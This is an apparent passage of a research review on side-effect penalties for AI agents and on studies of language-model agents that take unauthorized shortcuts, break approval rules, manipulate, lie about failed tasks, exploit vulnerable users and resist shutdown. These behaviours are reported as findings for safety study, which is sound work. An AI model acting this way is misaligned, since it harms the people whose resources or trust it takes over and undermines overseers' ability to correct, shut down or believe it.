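Suppose the sushi can be on the belt, set aside or eaten, and that γ_r = 1, so travel time doesn't matter. The agent can bring about all three states from either of the first two, but once the sushi is eaten, it can't return to the other two.

| What happens | Penalty against the starting state | Penalty against inaction |
|---|---|---|
| the person eats | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3 | 0 |
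| the agent sets the sushi aside | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent lowers it by 2/3 by taking the food away. Taking the food away doesn't lower the penalty when the baseline is inaction, but the agent also isn't penalized if it interferes for some other reason. A version that penalizes gains in reachability as well as losses would give a penalty of 2/3 for interfering.

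The same arithmetic applies to the vase, with "broken" in place of "eaten". If the measure penalizes only losses, there is no penalty for the rescued vase and the agent leaves it alone. But if γ_r = 0.99 and the vase takes three steps to break, "broken" is slightly harder to reach from the intact vase than from the broken one. The penalty is (1 − 0.99³) / 3, or about 0.01 per step. The agent already has its reward, so avoiding even this small penalty is a reason to put the vase back.

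### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure change by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_n, which may be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

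and gives the agent

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The division makes λ comparable between tasks. For example, if reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent can collect no auxiliary reward afterwards. The penalty then equals the divisor, so the agent gets 1 − λ. With the default λ of 0.67 it still reaches the goal, but with λ above 1 it never does.

The penalty covers gains in ability because avoiding shutdown greatly increases an agent's ability. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it is running, and γ = 0.996. Running forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. At the second step, disabling the switch is worth 250 and doing nothing is worth 1, so the penalty before scaling is 249.

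At the first step, however, doing nothing leaves the agent free to disable the switch at the second. Disabling the switch now and doing nothing are therefore worth the same, and the penalty is 0 (Turner and colleagues give 1, which is still far too low). The agent can thus disable its switch early with almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several more steps of inaction after each option and comparing the final states. The agent is still running if it disabled the switch and is switched off if it did nothing, so the penalty is large again.

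### Results by reference point

Both groups tested their penalties in grid worlds. The sushi and vase columns below show Krakovna and colleagues' tests of relative reachability and attainable utility. The other columns show Turner and colleagues' tests of AUP, in which a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it.

| Reference point | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Lets the pallet pass | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Leaves the off-switch |
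|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | mostly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| starting state | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| inaction | yes | only under some measures | yes | no | yes |
| stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An agent with no penalty did well in the first four columns, so the penalties created the interference and offsetting. Penalties did help in a world where the shortest route pushes a box irretrievably into a corner. The agent with no penalty always took that route, whereas agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility took the safer one with every reference point.

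*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP from these tiny worlds to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, and the reward included no penalty for destroying green ones. The paper measured side effects by comparing how the green cells evolved with how they would have evolved without the agent.

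| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP needed only a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state led to less damage than AUP in two of the static tasks. But when new cells kept appearing, this penalty counted all of them against the agent, which wandered about and usually earned no reward. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale, except that here the agent couldn't stop the changes.

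AUP depends heavily on the penalty weight λ, and at high values the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to scores from several overseers and adjusts its weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

### Harm that the agent ought to undo

Stepwise inaction removes good offsetting along with bad. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. With simulated future steps, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so shutting the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The older inaction reference does give the agent a reason to shut the door,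 because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to inaction from the start. They reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but this reward alone makes interference worse. Suppose food is present now and will be eaten by default, and a future task is equally likely to need the food present or eaten. With γ = 0.9 and the future reward weighted by β, and omitting a starting term common to both figures, preserving the food earns 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5)β = 0.855β, while letting the person eat earns 0.9 × 0.5β = 0.45β. This meets their formal test for an interference incentive, which is that some other policy earns more than the default one when the task reward is removed.

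Their fix gives the agent credit for a future task only to the extent that the default policy would also have left that task achievable. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the world is deterministic. In the sushi world, the fix reduced interference from once per episode to zero when calculated exactly, and from 0.64 to 0.05 when approximated with a neural network.

One proposal for preventing bad offsetting relies on the task reward, which should continue as long as the rescued vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no finished state. They suggest using a causal graph to identify which effects follow from reaching the goal, and forbidding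 the agent to undo those effects but no others. The agent would then have to leave the vase intact but could still close the open door. This seems the right distinction, but they leave open how to draw it for tasks without a clear goal.

### Where "doing nothing" has no clear meaning

A car on a motorway cannot stop safely the way a cleaning robot can. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that inaction on a winding road always leads to a crash. If the penalty is measured against inaction, a driving agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to define such a default for each task.

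Inaction has several meanings, even for a robot that can stand still. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein define it as the agent never having been switched on. A robot that is switched on and stands motionless in a doorway is also inactive, but it blocks people who want to get through.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a version of AUP that doesn't require choosing an action to count as inaction. It uses a symbolic inaction that leaves the world exactly as it was, and compares the agent's beliefs before and after a step. This definition is clear, but in a world where other things move it brings back part of the starting-state problem, because the agent is also penalized for changes that others make during the step. Nayebi ranks deference to people and access to the off-switch above low impact, which protects those two from interference but doesn't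 protect other things, such as a stranger's lunch.

Another candidate is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this idea to Kosoy, who proposed it as a standard for judging performance, not for measuring side effects. It would suit the car better than a no-op if a human is ready to drive.

### People and chance in the reference world

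People in the reference world respond to the robot's inaction. If the delivery robot never moves, the resident may phone the depot, and a second driver may bring the parcel. The robot's own delivery then changes very little relative to that world. If nobody would have phoned, the same delivery counts as a large change. The designer therefore has to predict whether the resident would phone in order to know how large the robot's penalty should be.

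The people may also change over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares how a person acts with an AI adviser to how they would act without one. Their unaided behaviour can in principle be observed at deployment, but people's skills fade with disuse. The paper treats the unaided behaviour as a fixed reference and leaves this drift to future work.

Chance causes a different difficulty. Suppose a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want the agent to leave the visitor alone when the visitor would knock over the vase, and to avoid breaking the vase itself when the visitor would not. Like path-specific scores, this requires knowing what would have happened on that particular occasion, which is practical only in a simulation.

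Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead, so that an agent isn't penalised for every gust of wind that its movements happen to alter. This would help in chaotic surroundings. But an agent that always stopped the visitor and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would match the reference probabilities exactly.

### Events that somebody should stop

These methods do not count a bad outcome as a side effect if it would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agent did not cause the outcome. The rule keeps the agent away from the sushi, but it also gives the agent no reason to put out a kitchen fire that somebody else started. If the penalty covers every difference from the reference, the agent is even penalized for putting the fire out. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller discovers a free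 way to capture carbon dioxide. A penalty on change would discourage the controller from using it.

A penalty could apply only to changes that make things worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes this approach, using the stepwise reference and averaging the losses over several imagined goals. But in early experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled their off-switch when they were penalized only for losses relative to inaction, because staying on increased what they could do. They left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains. A formula that counts only options cannot distinguish an agent that saves a kitchen from one that saves itself, so the designer again has to specify which changes are good.

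### Charging for actions instead of changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language-model agents without using a reference world. It gives them office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program then counts the agent's own successful actions that fall outside the list, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one.

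Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised action, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates by model ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models did worst on ambiguous requests, where they should have asked a question first but acted anyway in 38.8% of runs.

If a designer turned this count into a penalty, the penalty would not increase when a colleague moved a meeting, so the agent would have no reason to prevent the move. The agent also could not reduce its penalty by undoing earlier work. However, an agent that cancelled the wrong meeting might incur a second penalty for restoring it, unless the list allowed repairs. Somebody also has to write the list for every task, which a general penalty on side effects was supposed to make unnecessary.

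## Tests of language-model agents whose success depends on others

A count of unauthorised actions, like the one in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, doesn't show why an agent took them. An agent that cancels a whole series of meetings, for example, may have misread the request. To find out whether agents take over other people's inputs *because* their tasks depend on those inputs, researchers have to vary that dependence and keep the rest of the task the same.

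### Blocking the official route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks, such as covering a team's budget shortfall or continuing a software rollout during maintenance. Each task had an official route, such as requesting an extension, and a shortcut, which usually involved something that belonged to someone else, such as another team's money or a shutdown control. The agents worked in a simulated computer system with policies, logs and working tools. A program then checked the state of the system to see whether each agent had used the shortcut.

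Each model tried each task three times under eight conditions, which made 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| baseline, with a vague policy instead of a ban | 14 | 6.7% |
| baseline, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| as above, with existential stakes added | 3 | 1.4% |
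| shortcut permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The total is 86 runs, or 5.1%, but the policy allowed the shortcut in 18 of them. When the policy forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents used the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2%.

The last row is the most relevant to objectives that depend on others. When the official route is open, an agent can finish without touching anything that isn't its own, and agents completed the task in 98.9% of these runs. When the route is blocked, the agent, like the delivery robot at a closed door, can either report that the task is unfinished or take over the input that somebody else controls. Blocking the route raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Even so, only 12% of the blocked runs ended with the task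 complete.

The two permission rows help explain the result. Lifting the ban raised shortcut use by 6.2 points, so the ban had been stopping some agents from taking the shortcut. When the shortcut was still permitted but no longer helped, its use fell from 17 runs to one. This second change resembles the graphical test for incentives because it removes only the path from the shortcut to success.

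Stressing the importance of success had no comparable effect. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stressed it only when the official route was open, and an agent with an open route does not need a shortcut, however important success is. Whether high stakes matter when the route is blocked remains untested.

The averages also hide large differences between models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2%.

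Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the 86 cases and found three that looked like detection errors. In 74 of the other 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the limits. In one blocked budget task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 were each 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort out the transfer later.

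### Approvals that the user cannot give

The newer *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which a user hands the agent a task and leaves. In almost all of them, the agent can fully complete the task only by going ahead without someone's required approval or consent, or despite their hold. For example, a payment may need two signatures and have only one. The rule the agent would have to break appears either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task refers to.

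They also varied *persistence*. In the persistent runs, the instructions told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and an automated message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average violation rates for 12 open-weight models:

| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

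Missing a rule was rarely why agents broke it. In the persistent runs, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen in 98.3% of document-rule violations. Violation rates for document rules in these runs ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so the average represents few of the models.

The average rates for document rules are much higher than the 17.6% for blocked routes in *Instrumental Choices*, and the rates for rules in the user's instructions are lower, but the two studies used different models, tasks and instructions. Lee and colleagues also gave the agents no way to contact the person whose approval was missing, so an agent could only either stop or break the rule.

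### Influencing what other agents decide

In these tests the agent could directly seize what it needed, but often success depends on a decision that the agent can only influence. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) studied six models in six environments of this second kind in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They define manipulation as influencing someone by distorting, withholding or arranging information in ways that undermine an informed decision.

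| Environment | What the researchers measured | Strongest factor |
|---|---|---|
| bargaining over 100 tokens | overstating one's own valuation by more than 10% | reward |
| debate before three jurors | shift in the jurors' beliefs towards a false claim | difficulty |
| village with a common fund | share of tokens kept back from the fund | instructions |
| sales to a scripted buyer | misleading or false answers | difficulty |
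| hiring committee | bias in the agent's private first rating | difficulty |
| sorting a user's email | hiding messages on a particular topic | instructions |

The instructions had five levels, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. Reward and difficulty each had three levels, with difficulty being roughly how much the agent needed manipulation to succeed. With repetitions, this made 13,590 scenarios.

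In the bargaining game, each side states how much it values the tokens and receives a share in proportion. If both sides value them at 10 and say so, each gets 50 tokens. If one side claims 30 while the other is honest, it gets 75. The reward factor was a penalty for misstatement. At the highest penalty, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

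Rates varied widely between models and between environments. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld 99.7% of its tokens in the village but misled the buyer in only 19% of its answers. In the email task, also with permission, Llama misdirected messages on the unwelcome topic at a rate 72 percentage points higher than other messages, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed essentially no difference.

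Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five environments. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 would mean no relation. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. They conclude that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model.

The resulting practical advice, that a good score in one environment shouldn't reassure anyone about another, is sound. The claim about traits is less secure. Each correlation is based on the ranking of only six models, so chance can change it a lot. The measures also capture different things. Keeping tokens back is selfish but needn't mislead anyone, and committee members give their first rating before anybody speaks. The debate measure captures whether persuasion works, while the sales measure captures whether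 the agent attempts deception. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured attempts at manipulation and their success separately, with human participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

The sales task comes closest to a case where the honest route to success is blocked. The agent can sell a good product by answering honestly, but if the product is defective, honest answers lose the sale, and the agent can succeed only if the buyer believes something false. Product quality affected deception more than three times as strongly as instructions or rewards did.

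Zaman and colleagues also found that describing a reward in the prompt had little effect unless the reward changed the payoffs of the game. This fits the weak effect of stakes in *Instrumental Choices*, although the comparison is rough because the environments' measures use different scales.

### Training on other people's approval

When an agent is trained on user ratings, other people decide whether it succeeds. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on that such training can teach a model to manipulate and deceive. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' reactions.

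In one environment the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The trained model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

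In a second environment, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Adding safety data to the training barely reduced this behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. As in the recommender simulation, the system could change the users who supplied its reward.

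*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of these environments and trained 11 models. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in general advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). When the researchers recast the general adviser as a therapist, the link between size and exploitation disappeared.

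In the therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size was not what protected users. Eshuijs and colleagues trained by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so training could reinforce only what a model already tended to write. Williams and colleagues instead selected the best- and worst-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data. In both advice settings, asking the user a question also raised the ratings, so a model could improve its ratings without causing harm.

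Competition for an audience has a similar effect, though a smaller one than readers might infer from the headline numbers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models on the choices of simulated buyers, voters and social-media readers. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in one model's disinformation, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The other model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the same task.

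Evidence from real users is scarcer, and the effects are milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on predicted heart-emoji reactions. In a live test, the version that gave these predictions the most weight received 28% more hearts but was somewhat less helpful. They also found that too much optimisation produced repetitive affectionate sign-offs. Such sign-offs can influence the rating without improving the chatbot's work, though they did users little harm.

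### Ambiguity, test recognition and habit

An agent may take over someone else's input because its instructions are unclear. The best-studied example is a test from Palisade Research in which a model learns that its machine will shut down before it finishes its task. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's sabotage to a misguided attempt to finish the task. The model stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

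Clearer wording did not stop every model from resisting shutdown. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that some OpenAI models still resisted when told to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials, models obeyed the instruction less often when it came from the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it came from the user.

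Ambiguity explains part of the newer results too. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took 14 shortcuts under the vague policy and four under the clear ban. The ban was equally clear when the route was blocked, but a ban in a policy file doesn't settle whether the file outranks the user's request. Lee and colleagues found that agents gave the user's goal as their reason in 83% of sampled violations. Many of these agents seem to have given the user's request too much authority, which is a different fault from wanting power.

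Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of recognition in 11 transcripts. In ten of them the agent did not use the shortcut. In the other, a Gemini agent noted that it might be in a safety test and used the shortcut anyway. Eleven runs are too few to explain the overall pattern, but nobody can count the runs in which a model recognised the test without writing so. Models that recognise a test might behave unusually well, making the measured rates too low, or treat the exercise as a game, making the rates too high. Zaman and colleagues did not measure recognition.

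Learned habit is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests two origins for manipulative behaviour: imitation of text from the internet, and training that rewards approval from human raters. The useless-shortcut condition is evidence against a habit of taking any available shortcut, but not against a habit of finishing tasks by any means that works, which would produce the same results as calculating payoffs. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a 2026 incident in which agents trained for persistence increasingly used out-of-bounds methods on tasks they couldn't solve. If habit is the cause, rewriting the objective in the prompt may change little, and the behaviour has to be corrected in training.

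### Scoring the same task in two ways

None of these studies isolates the effect of the objective's form. Li, Fung and colleagues come fairly close in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They ran each scenario twice, once with an order to achieve the outcome and once with only a performance target that rewarded it. Violation rates for 12 models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%. But in both versions the agent was judged on the outcome, never on its own part alone.

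A small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices* did change what counted as success. Two Gemini models repeated three of the blocked tasks, with 18 runs per condition.

| Change to the blocked task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| none | 13 of 18 |
| general reminder to report obstacles | 4 of 18 |
| explicit statement of the task's limits | 4 of 18 |
| report of the obstacle counts as completion | 4 of 18 |

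After the last change, the agent no longer needs the shortcut to succeed, because it controls whether it tries the official route and reports the obstacle. But a reminder alone worked just as well, so the trial cannot show that the new definition of success made the difference.

A cleaner experiment would keep the task, tools, policy and reminders identical and change only how the agent is scored. Suppose an agent needs money from another team to cover a shortfall, and the finance department must approve the transfer. One version would score the agent on whether the shortfall was covered, and the other on whether it asked for approval and recorded the reply.

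| What happens | Outcome score | Own-part score |
|---|---|---|
| agent asks, finance approves | 1 | 1 |
| agent asks, finance refuses, agent stops | 0 | 1 |
| agent asks, finance refuses, agent takes the money | 1 | 1 |
| agent takes the money without asking | 1 | 0 |
| agent does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If finance refuses, taking the money gains the agent a point under the outcome score and nothing under the own-part score. The own-part score doesn't penalize the theft either, so a new penalty couldn't explain fewer thefts after a refusal. Researchers would test both scores with finance agreeing and with finance refusing. If the form of the objective matters, a refusal should lead to many more thefts under the outcome score and few or none under the own-part score.

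The trial would need to be larger than the Gemini follow-up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17.6% to 8.8%, researchers would need about 230 independent runs per condition. They would also need many more than seven tasks, since repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome.

Researchers should also train copies of one model on the two scores, since a score that appears only in the prompt may have little effect. In the failed booking example, one copy could learn from the user's rating, and the other from whether it tried to book and truthfully reported the result. Testing each copy under both scores would help show whether it is responding to the current objective or repeating a habit from training.

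The simulated finance department should respond to how well the agent makes its case. Otherwise the own-part score could overstate how well the agent did its part, because an agent can earn it with one careless request.
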